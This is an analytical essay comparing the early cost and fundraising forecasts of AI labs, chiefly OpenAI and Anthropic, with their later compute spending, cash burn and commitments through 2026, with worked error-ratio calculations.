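The founders' estimate of how much money they needed rose quickly in the second half of 2017. In July, Sutskever asked for $17 million to $18 million for the next year's hardware. By late August, he and Brockman wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, because they thought their data center alone would cost $100 million. Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to the lab, wrote these figures down after talking with them.

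In November, Brockman wrote in private notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The lab spent $51.5 million in 2018, about a third of Brockman's upper bound. This was slightly more than it took in that year, so it could hardly have spent much more. The bound was correct but too loose to be much help in planning the year.

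In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Contributions in 2018 and 2019 totaled $83.5 million, which was closer to Altman's estimate.

By then Musk had decided that the whole approach was too small. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told him that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and guessed that it might now be spending half a billion a year. The guess was fair, since DeepMind's total expenses for 2017 were $442 million. Karpathy concluded that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete with Google and suggested attaching it to Tesla. Musk agreed and left the board in February.

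On December 17, 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. But the nonprofit ended the year with about $19 million in cash, which would have lasted less than five months at the 2018 rate of spending. Altman's forecast probably relied on the first investment in the new company, which he told Musk about in March 2019.

Musk answered on December 26 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, and he put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically. Altman's draft announcement of March 2019 said that OpenAI had needed to grow much faster than its founders had planned and that it expected to raise "many billions of dollars in upcoming years".

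Musk was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year, but wrong about how soon. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to a lawyer for Musk quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That averages billions a year, but OpenAI became a serious rival to Google well before it was spending nearly that much. Where's Your Ed At reported from OpenAI's audited accounts that its total costs had reached $12.5 billion by 2024, so Musk's figure would have been too low for that year.

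In November 2017, Brockman recorded Musk predicting that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that OpenAI wanted $10 billion. Donors never gave the nonprofit anything close to that, and OpenAI raised its billions from investors instead. It was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Emails from a lawsuit

Nearly all of these documents became public because of the fight between Musk and OpenAI. OpenAI published emails in March and December 2024. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through the court, and in January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts from them, complaining that the lawyers had picked out misleading fragments. A jury ruled for OpenAI on May 18, 2026, but we can't tell from the verdict whether the published emails are a fair sample.

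The emails OpenAI published are probably not a representative sample of its early estimates. OpenAI wanted to show that everyone involved, including Musk, knew by 2017 that donations could never pay for AGI, since this explained why it had turned to investors. It therefore had a reason to publish emails with large numbers but no reason to look for ones with small numbers. Blacked-out passages, including one directly after Brockman's staff plan, make the record even harder to judge.

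OpenAI's March 2024 post says that its founders realized in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year", but the emails OpenAI has released from that year give lower figures. Sutskever expected to need less than $10 billion of hardware in total, and in November Brockman wanted at most $150 million for the coming year. The phrase in the post matches Musk's email of December 2018 much better. People at OpenAI may well have discussed such sums in early 2017, but the post's account may also be influenced by hindsight.

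If OpenAI chose the emails that made its founders look most aware of the costs, the costs they typically expected in 2017 were probably even lower, which strengthens the main finding.

### Compute spending from 2017 to 2026

On May 5, 2026, Brockman testified at the trial that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars, and that it expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, as Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) reports. That is about 1,700 times more in nine years:

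(50,000 ÷ 30)^(1/9) ≈ 2.3

Spending therefore grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year on average.

Brockman's figure for 2017 doesn't match OpenAI's tax return, which reports total spending of $28.7 million that year, including only $7.9 million on cloud computing. He may have been thinking of total spending, or of 2018, when the cloud bill was $30.6 million. He may also have been valuing discounted compute at its full price, since the terms Microsoft first offered in 2016 would have let OpenAI pay a sixth of the list price. If the starting point is $7.9 million, compute spending grew about 6,300-fold, or by a factor of 2.6 a year. Using the lower starting point raises the total growth about fourfold but has little effect on the yearly rate, because the difference is spread over nine years.

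OpenAI used its computers for research in 2017, but in 2026 it also uses them to run ChatGPT, so the two years' spending is not directly comparable. In 2025, on top of the $10.59 billion for research, OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion in cost of revenue, mostly for serving users, according to Quartz (2026). Research was 64% of the combined amount. If that share holds in 2026, about $32 billion of the $50 billion is for research, and research spending would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year from the $7.9 million of 2017. Serving users therefore explains very little of the growth rate, although it adds a great deal to the total.

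The $50 billion was also still a forecast when Brockman gave it, with nearly eight months of the year to go.

Staff grew much more slowly than spending on compute. Even 10,000 employees would be only about 180 times the 55 people of July 2017.

### The $10 billion estimate

In his July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially each year, but that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 alone is five times that, and Reuters reports that the company aims to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030. His estimate looks far too low next to these figures, but they cover spending after the date by which he thought OpenAI might have AGI.

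A fairer test is to work out what path of spending he had in mind. Suppose that hardware spending starts at his $12 million in the first year and grows by a fixed factor g each year, until the total over n years reaches $10 billion. In millions of dollars,

12 × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = 10,000

The growth factor g is about 2.4 if AGI arrived in mid-2025, at the end of his window (n = 8), and about 3.6 if it arrived in mid-2023 (n = 6). Because $10 billion was a ceiling, these are the fastest growth rates his estimate allowed. OpenAI's actual compute spending grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year, near the lower end of that range.

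On the slower path, he would have expected to spend about $5.8 billion in the eighth year. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025 were $10.59 billion, 1.8 times as much. The comparison is rough because he was talking about buying hardware, while the payments to Microsoft are largely rent, which also covers power and buildings. Still, being low by a factor of about two after eight years is very good, since it amounts to an error of less than 10% a year.

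Sutskever's forecast of what OpenAI would spend was therefore much better than it first appears, but he was wrong about what the money would achieve. With chips 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, $10 billion would have bought far more computation than it did. He did not explain how he arrived at $10 billion, but if he assumed even a small part of that speedup, the computation he thought AGI needed would have cost far more than $10 billion at the speeds chips actually reached. Better algorithms have since made up some of the difference, though nobody can say how much without knowing his calculation.

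It may still be possible to build AGI for less than $10 billion. OpenAI has spent more than that and, by common agreement, has not built AGI, so the figure was too low for the route OpenAI took. But another lab might have found a cheaper route. OpenAI also spent some of its research money on improving products, which an organization interested only in AGI could have skipped. And even if the first lab to build AGI spends far more than $10 billion, a later one might not have to.

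It isn't clear which hardware Sutskever meant. If he meant everything OpenAI would buy along the way, the equivalent spending has already passed $10 billion. If he meant only the cluster that trains the final model, his estimate could still prove correct. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, so $10 billion would have bought a dozen such clusters. It would now buy about a quarter of a one-gigawatt data center, which Epoch AI currently prices at $38 billion.

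On either reading, no amount of spending by OpenAI can refute the claim that AGI *can* be built for less than a given sum, although a single lab could confirm it by building AGI for less. Only the parts of the email that give a date and a price are useful for setting a budget, and the twelve-month hardware budget was the most accurate of these.

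## Anthropic and other labs founded since 2021

Sutskever made his 2017 estimate a year before OpenAI trained its first GPT model, so he had little evidence to base it on. Anthropic's founders had much more when they started the company in 2021. They came from OpenAI, which had released GPT-3 in 2020, and two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had helped work out how a language model's performance improves with the compute used to train it. If forecasts improve with experience, theirs should have been more accurate than his.

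### Before the first product

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. It said the first round would pay for research and for prototypes of reliable, steerable AI systems. The second was for large-scale infrastructure to study the safety of models that need a lot of compute. Anthropic gave no yearly budget, staff target or number of chips in either funding announcement, so there is no founding forecast to compare with what it later needed.

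Dominguez recounts in *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked* (2026) that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the second round, and that Anthropic had about 100 employees and no product in late 2022. The $580 million raised in that round was about a third more than Anthropic's compute bill for 2023, so it would not have lasted long once the company began training larger models.

When Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, it still listed safety research as a purpose, but by then it also wanted to buy compute to meet customer demand and to expand its products.

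### The 2023 fundraising deck

Anthropic's first detailed forecast became public in April 2023, when TechCrunch obtained the slides for its next funding round. Anthropic planned a "frontier model", provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. It expected this to cost $1 billion over 18 months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It also hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, whereas that March it had reportedly been seeking $300 million, which would have brought its total funding to $1.3 billion, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*.

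Anthropic estimated that the model would need about 10^25 FLOP of training compute, on clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. TechCrunch wrongly described this as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models. Epoch AI estimated at the time that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, had used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval of about 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. By that estimate, Anthropic's planned model would have used about half as much compute as one already on sale. Google's Minerva, from June 2022, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third as much as Anthropic planned. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about one and a half orders of magnitude less than planned.

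"Ten times more capable" has no agreed unit, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Anthropic may have meant ten times the compute of the best models before GPT-4. That would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the figure in the deck.

The compute and the money in the deck fit together well. Most labs then trained on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour,

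10^25 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 36 million chip-hours ≈ $71 million

Twenty thousand such chips would have finished the run in about two and a half months. The run would have used about 7% of the $1 billion, close to the 9.6% of research compute that OpenAI used for final runs in 2024. Anthropic seems to have understood in early 2023 that most of a model's cost comes from outside its final training run. Sutskever didn't discuss this in his 2017 email.

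Anthropic's later spending allows a rough check of the $1 billion forecast. Its compute bill was $433 million in 2023. According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, the bill for 2025 was $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure, so 2024 was about $2.4 billion. Three quarters of the 2023 and 2024 bills comes to about $2 billion for the 18 months after the leak. That is twice the forecast, but it includes the cost of serving customers and of every other model Anthropic was working on. The $1 billion may have been close for the one model it was meant to cover.

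Anthropic's two-year fundraising target was too low. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023, and Google committed $2 billion the next month, so Anthropic had passed the target in about half a year. Amazon promised another $4 billion in November 2024. Counting only these two investors gives an error ratio of at least 2.

Anthropic also told investors to hurry, because it believed that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If that is right, money raised in 2023 is worth far more than the same sum in 2027. Those cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the claim, but the early evidence doesn't support it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a rough third quarter of 2026 in which Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, partly over the quality of its models. Mowshowitz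 also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which doesn't fit with Anthropic having the kind of lead it described to investors.

The strongest argument for the claim is that such a feedback loop may be starting. In an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A lab that reached such a threshold first could pull away from its rivals, though they have access to strong models too.

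### What the prospectus shows

Anthropic publicly disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, though its co-founders keep just over half of most shareholder votes. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

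Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, says that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in those six months on computing for research, on top of $2.4 billion in cost of revenue, mostly for serving customers. The $9.7 billion figure, widely quoted from the filing, needs correcting because it exceeds the company's entire compute bill. R&D World gives $9.74 billion as total research and development spending, which must include researchers' pay. If all of the $2.4 billion was for compute, about $6.5 billion of the compute bill was left for research and everything else.

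Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% in a year while its revenue rose 1,300%, so serving customers took a much smaller share of its revenue. This is one of the main reasons its cash position differed so much from its plans.

Anthropic has used up little of the money it has raised. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Less than a month later it received $91.6 billion from its share sale and about $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Nvidia and five other companies, before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). That brings the total raised to about $259 billion.

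Anthropic raised far more than the 2023 deck's goal of $5 billion. But by October 2026, nearly six years after its founding, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, net. Customers paid for most of its other spending. The deck's figure was therefore much closer to the outside money Anthropic used than to the total it raised.

The press reports on the 2023 deck mention no staff plan. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, a factor of about 2.7 a year. Its compute bill has grown by a factor of about 4 a year, so it has added computers much faster than people, as OpenAI has. Pay is still a large cost, though much of it is in stock rather than cash. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in staff costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

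### Why the commitment totals differ

News reports published less than two months apart put Anthropic's future compute commitments at between $475 billion and $900 billion. Some of the increase came from new contracts, but most of it came from differences in what the reports counted.

The September figure of $518 billion came from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covered six partners over a decade. The October filing gave no total, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Kahn counted $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases, while Mowshowitz reached roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave its own total a week later and raised it on November 10, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports.

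| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | At least $518 billion | Six partners, from a draft | Dina |
| October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases only | Kahn |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | Rijo |
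| November 10 | $900.9 billion | A comparable total, updated | EconoTimes |

The commitment to Google was $111.1 billion in the September draft, $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion on November 2. It rose by about $10 billion, while the headline total rose by $377 billion.

Even the November 2 figure could reasonably have been much lower or higher. It includes about $213.8 billion in cancellable or conditional deals, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Without them, the total is about $682 billion. The original figure also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding those payments to it gives more than $1 trillion.

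The best forecast to check soon is the $70.7 billion that Anthropic is due to pay in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter compute bill of $9.863 billion comes to $39.5 billion a year, so payments at the committed rate would be about 1.8 times as high. The comparison is inexact because a payment can fall due before or after the expense appears in the accounts. The company also expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

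Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained how the company decides what to sign. It has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring, he said in December 2025, so it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Suppose that a dollar of capacity too little costs the company u and a dollar too much costs it o. The cheapest plan on average is then to buy enough for the percentile

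u ÷ (u + o)

The 10th percentile is the right choice if o is nine times u, which is plausible for a company that unused contracts could bankrupt. But if Amodei's probabilities are accurate, demand will exceed the plan nine times out of ten, and Anthropic will have to buy the extra compute late. It did this in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute. Because Amodei plans this way, Anthropic's commitments are probably lower than its best guess of what it will need.

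### Compute per model

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capability. The 10^26 figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out, and many of the models used considerably less.

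Three years after Anthropic planned a model of about 10^25 FLOP, most of its models were still within a factor of ten of that number. The planned spending of $1 billion over 18 months averages $167 million a quarter, but Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 59 times that. The deck contained no compute forecast for 2026, so neither comparison strictly tests its accuracy, but they show that a good estimate of one model's compute is a poor guide to what the company will spend.

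A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million at Denain and Wu's central prices. Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter would have paid for 44 such runs, so Anthropic must have spent nearly all of the money on other things.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest could have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, probably did. In one of his scenarios, Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be 30 times the figure in the deck, which would make the forecast look less impressive for the largest models, but the compute would still cost only about $675 million, or 7% of the third-quarter bill.

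The kind of operation Kaplan was counting also matters. Recent chips can usually do at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ in cost by a factor of two or more. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, which investors would like to hear, but McCandlish said that releasing the information would hurt the company competitively.

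### When Anthropic would stop burning cash

The Information reported that in early 2026 Anthropic pushed back when it expected to become cash flow positive, from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic had raised its revenue forecast to as much as $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027, but expected the costs of training and running its models to grow even faster.

Anthropic's cash flow turned positive almost at once. Mowshowitz puts it at $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and Sacra gives operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. If Anthropic was forecasting the same measure, it was wrong by about two years. But it may have been forecasting cash flow after capital spending, which is a stricter test. Cash flow could also turn negative again in 2027.

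Most of the forecast error came from revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 1.8 times its highest forecast for the whole year, which it made less than a year ago. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's $17 billion, the error ratio for 2026 will be 2.8. Compute costs also rose quickly, but not as fast as revenue.

Cash burn is hard to forecast because it is the difference between two large numbers, and a lab can be wrong about both. A lab that expects costs of $30 billion and revenue of $20 billion would forecast a burn of $10 billion. If costs come in 20% higher and revenue 80% higher, both reach $36 billion and the lab burns no cash.

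The positive cash flow also looks better than the profits do. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the nine months. Stock-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations lower profit without using cash. The second-quarter profit also benefited from a reduced rate that Anthropic paid SpaceX for compute in May and June, before the full price of $1.25 billion a month applied, according to Analytics Drift. A 40% discount on those two months would account for the entire operating profit, but not for the $6.6 billion of cash.

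In the third quarter, compute spending rose by about 78% while revenue rose by 47%, and the company returned to an operating loss. Its warnings about costs therefore had some basis, and they may still prove right for 2027.

Anthropic's forecast for a single quarter was much more accurate. According to press reports cited by Augment Pulse, it projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, 6% above the projection. Operating profit was 74% above the projection, although the difference of $415 million was smaller in dollars than the difference in revenue.

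### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two other labs founded since 2021 have made far fewer public forecasts that can be checked. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with the aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe" but gave no budget. That December, the company said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it wanted to raise up to $1 billion and had raised about $135 million. By June 2025, it was burning about $1 billion a month, according to Bloomberg. The filing covered only one fundraising round, so we can't infer from it what Musk thought the work would cost. He probably never believed that $1 billion would be enough, since he had told OpenAI in 2018 that it needed billions a year.

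xAI is now part of SpaceX, and it has become one of Anthropic's suppliers. Their agreements could bring Anthropic up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, Dina reports. At the full rate, Anthropic's monthly payment is slightly more than xAI was reportedly burning in mid-2025. The rent makes xAI's spending hard to compare with any early plan, because part of what it spent on data centers now earns money from a rival's models.

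Safe Superintelligence is closer to OpenAI's original design. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they said its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. They raised $1 billion that September, when they had about ten employees, and said they would spend it on computing power and hiring. They raised another $2 billion in April 2025. They haven't published a total budget or accounts, so outsiders can't tell how fast they are spending the money.

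Sutskever argued in November 2025 that the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised goes further than it seems, because larger labs use so much of their compute to serve customers and develop products. Anthropic's accounts support his argument only in part. Its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was at most 27% of its compute bill. Some of the remaining $6.5 billion surely went on products, but unless most of it did, Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total when Sutskever made his argument.

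## OpenAI's cost projections since 2025

By 2025 OpenAI had audited accounts, a finance department and hundreds of millions of users, and it was forecasting only one to five years ahead. Its forecasts should therefore have been much more accurate than its founders' 2017 forecasts.

### Four forecasts of cash burn

OpenAI has published hardly any of its cost forecasts, and most of the figures come from press reports of internal documents. The cash-burn figures all come from one news outlet, The Information, so other articles that repeat them don't confirm them. Two articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), list the forecasts from early 2025, autumn 2025 and early 2026. The latest forecast comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*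 (2026). According to Ehsan's *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (2026), OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The table gives cash burn in billions of dollars:

| Year | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 9 | 8 (actual) | 8 (actual) |
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | – |
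| 2029 | surplus of 12 | 8 | 51 | – |
| 2030 | surplus of 41 | surplus of 38 | surplus of 39 | – |
| Total burn, 2025 to 2029 | 34 | 116 | 226 | – |

In about a year, OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2025 to 2029 rose from $34 billion to $226 billion. The $34 billion is slightly uncertain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025) cites an April 2025 report that OpenAI would burn $46 billion over four years, as in the table, but generate only about $2 billion in 2029. The total would then be $44 billion, and the later increase would still be fivefold.

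The December forecast is much worse than the previous one for 2026 and better for 2027. The two-year total has barely changed, from $82 billion in early 2026 to $85 billion. But OpenAI now expects much more revenue in 2027 than it did in February, so its projected costs have still risen a lot.

### Error ratios by horizon

We can score only the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 so far, and the outcome for 2026 is itself an estimate with a month to go. The horizon here runs from the forecast to the end of the year it covers, and the dollar figures are in billions:

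| Year | Forecast from | Years ahead | Forecast burn | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Autumn 2025 | 0.3 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | 0.8 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | Early 2026 | 0.9 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 1.3 | 17 | 45 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | Early 2025 | 1.8 | 8 | 45 | 5.6 |

OpenAI's errors grow quickly the further ahead it forecasts, but its accuracy has also varied between forecasts made equally far ahead. It forecast 2025 well at the start of that year, but forecast 2026 badly at the start of 2026. Two years of outcomes are too few to show which is typical.

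The yearly errors for the three forecasts of 2026 are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.6, ordered from the shortest horizon to the longest. Sutskever's 2017 estimate of $10 billion was too low by less than 10% a year, assuming the slower path to AGI that it allowed for.

That comparison is unfair to OpenAI because burn magnifies errors in revenue and costs, as it did for Anthropic. Adding expected revenue to expected burn roughly gives the company's total cash spending. For 2026, that total was $47 billion in the autumn 2025 forecast, $55 billion in the early 2026 forecast and $80 billion in December. The error ratios fall to 1.7 and 1.5, and the yearly error is about 1.5 in both cases. This is much better than for burn, but still poor for a company forecasting its own spending a year ahead. By comparison, Sutskever's twelve-month hardware budget had an error ratio of about 1.1.

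OpenAI's early results for 2026 were misleading. Ehsan reports that the company burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, a rate of about $15 billion a year, which is well under its $25 billion forecast. To reach $45 billion, it has to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

Losses and total spending are both poor substitutes for cash burn when judging these forecasts. Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*, reported an expected loss of $5 billion for 2024, more than twice the roughly $2 billion OpenAI burned that year. Its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $13.5 billion, but that includes pay in stock, and 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？*, warns against treating it as cash burn. According to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, OpenAI expected to spend about $22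 billion in 2025. Where's Your Ed At later reported audited spending of $34 billion. Much of the apparent overrun is probably non-cash costs, since revenue plus burn came to only $21 billion that year.

OpenAI raised its forecast of 2026 cash burn three times in a row. If a forecast uses everything its makers know, the next revision should be about as likely to go down as up. Three increases in a row would then happen by chance about one time in eight, so they are weak evidence of bias by themselves. The 2028 forecast also rose, from $11 billion to $47 billion to $85 billion, but this adds little evidence because the same changes in the plan probably drove both sets of revisions.

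### The surplus in 2030

The forecast for 2030 hardly changed while everything before it did. OpenAI expected a surplus of $41 billion, then $38 billion, then $39 billion.

Over the same period, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by more than $100 billion. The Decoder reported that the autumn 2025 forecast was $200 billion, about 15% above the previous one, which must have been about $174 billion. By February 2026 OpenAI expected more than $280 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Subtracting the expected surplus from each revenue forecast gives expected cash costs for 2030 of about $133 billion, then $162 billion, then $241 billion. Between the first and last forecasts, expected revenue rose by about $106 billion and expected costs by about $108 billion.

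Two independent forecasts would be very unlikely to move together like that. If revenue and costs had each shifted by 10% for unrelated reasons, the surplus would typically have moved by more than $30 billion. OpenAI probably treats a surplus of about $40 billion as a target. A company chooses much of its own spending, so OpenAI may simply plan to spend whatever it earns above that amount. Or someone may have adjusted the assumptions until the plan ended in a profit that investors would accept. In either case, the 2030 figure reflects OpenAI's goal and is almost useless for predicting what AI will cost.

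Adding revenue and burn for each year of the autumn 2025 forecast shows what the target requires. Cash costs roughly double each year, from $22 billion in 2025 to $47 billion in 2026 and $95 billion in 2027, then rise by half to $147 billion in 2028. After that they nearly stop growing, at $153 billion in 2029 and $162 billion in 2030, while revenue doubles from its 2028 level. OpenAI put the most favorable part of the forecast in the final years, so nobody could check it for years.

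In the early 2026 forecast, OpenAI would go from burning $51 billion in 2029 to generating $39 billion in 2030, an improvement of $90 billion in one year. In the early 2025 forecast, the improvement between those years was $29 billion.

Outsiders were more pessimistic, and so far they look more accurate. In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of funding by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's own forecast at the time implied a net burn of $78 billion from 2025 through 2030, and by February it implied $187 billion. HSBC's figure is what remains after counting money OpenAI already has or can draw on, so the bank expected the burn itself to be even higher.

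### Three totals for compute

OpenAI's long-range compute figures seem to swing even more than its burn forecasts. Smith reports that in November 2025 OpenAI said it had committed to $1.4 trillion in deals over eight years. In February 2026 it told investors its compute target was about $600 billion by 2030, which looked like a big cut. Compute and infrastructure came to about $856 billion in a July presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

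The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may not have been a cut at all, because the two figures cover different periods. Suppose that OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Brockman testified it would, and that spending then grows by a fixed factor g each year until the eight-year total reaches $1.4 trillion. In billions of dollars,

50 × (1 + g + g² + … + g⁷) = 1,400

Solving gives g ≈ 1.34, so the first five years account for only about $490 billion. A company on that path could announce $1.4 trillion through 2033 and $600 billion through 2030 without canceling anything.

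The planned electrical capacity supports this reading. HSBC understood OpenAI to be aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and in April 2026 OpenAI gave investors a figure of 30 gigawatts. Capacity therefore fell by 17%, while the dollar total fell by 57%. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, 36 gigawatts would cost $1.37 trillion to build, which is close to the $1.4 trillion in deals. That total may therefore include the full cost of chips and buildings that partners would buy and OpenAI would rent. Some of the deals may also never turn into spending. Ehsan notes that some of OpenAI's investors have questioned its nonbinding commitments.

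The increase after February was more clearly real, but its size depends on what each total includes. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a 25% rise in July. 金融界's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元 计划斥资超300亿美元建数据中心* (2026) describes the same $750 billion as spending on cloud services, while Ehsan calls it commitments. The $856 billion in the July presentation also covers infrastructure. In autumn 2025, OpenAI planned to spend nearly $100 billion on its own data centers and custom chips by 2030. Adding that to the $750 billion for cloud services gives about $850 billion, so the two July totals could easily be the same forecast with and without OpenAI's own data centers and chips.

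In internal documents from February, OpenAI put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion, 11% above the target it gave publicly that month. The rise to $856 billion is 29% when measured from the internal figure, compared with 43% from the public target.

### How burn can fall while compute costs rise

The July presentation also included a forecast of negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 through 2030, compared with about $305 billion in OpenAI's May projection. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after capital spending, so a negative figure is roughly its cash burn. Stan points out that the burn forecast improved while the compute forecast got worse, and attributes this to partners financing much of the construction.

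However, the fall in expected burn is measured from May, while the increase in compute is measured from February. The early 2026 forecast implies a net burn of $179 billion for 2026 through 2030. If OpenAI used the same measure throughout, its expected burn rose by about $100 billion between February and July, along with its compute bill, and the fall since May reversed only a small part of an earlier rise.

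Compute costs and burn can still move in opposite directions, because

burn = cash paid for compute + other cash costs − cash from customers

Partners affect the first term. If OpenAI builds a data center for $50 billion, its burn rises by $50 billion during construction. If a partner builds it and charges OpenAI $12 billion a year for five years, OpenAI pays $60 billion in total, but its burn rises by only $12 billion in the first year. If the center opens in 2029, most of the rent is due after 2030, outside the forecast period, so the forecast shows less burn even though OpenAI pays $10 billion more for the center.

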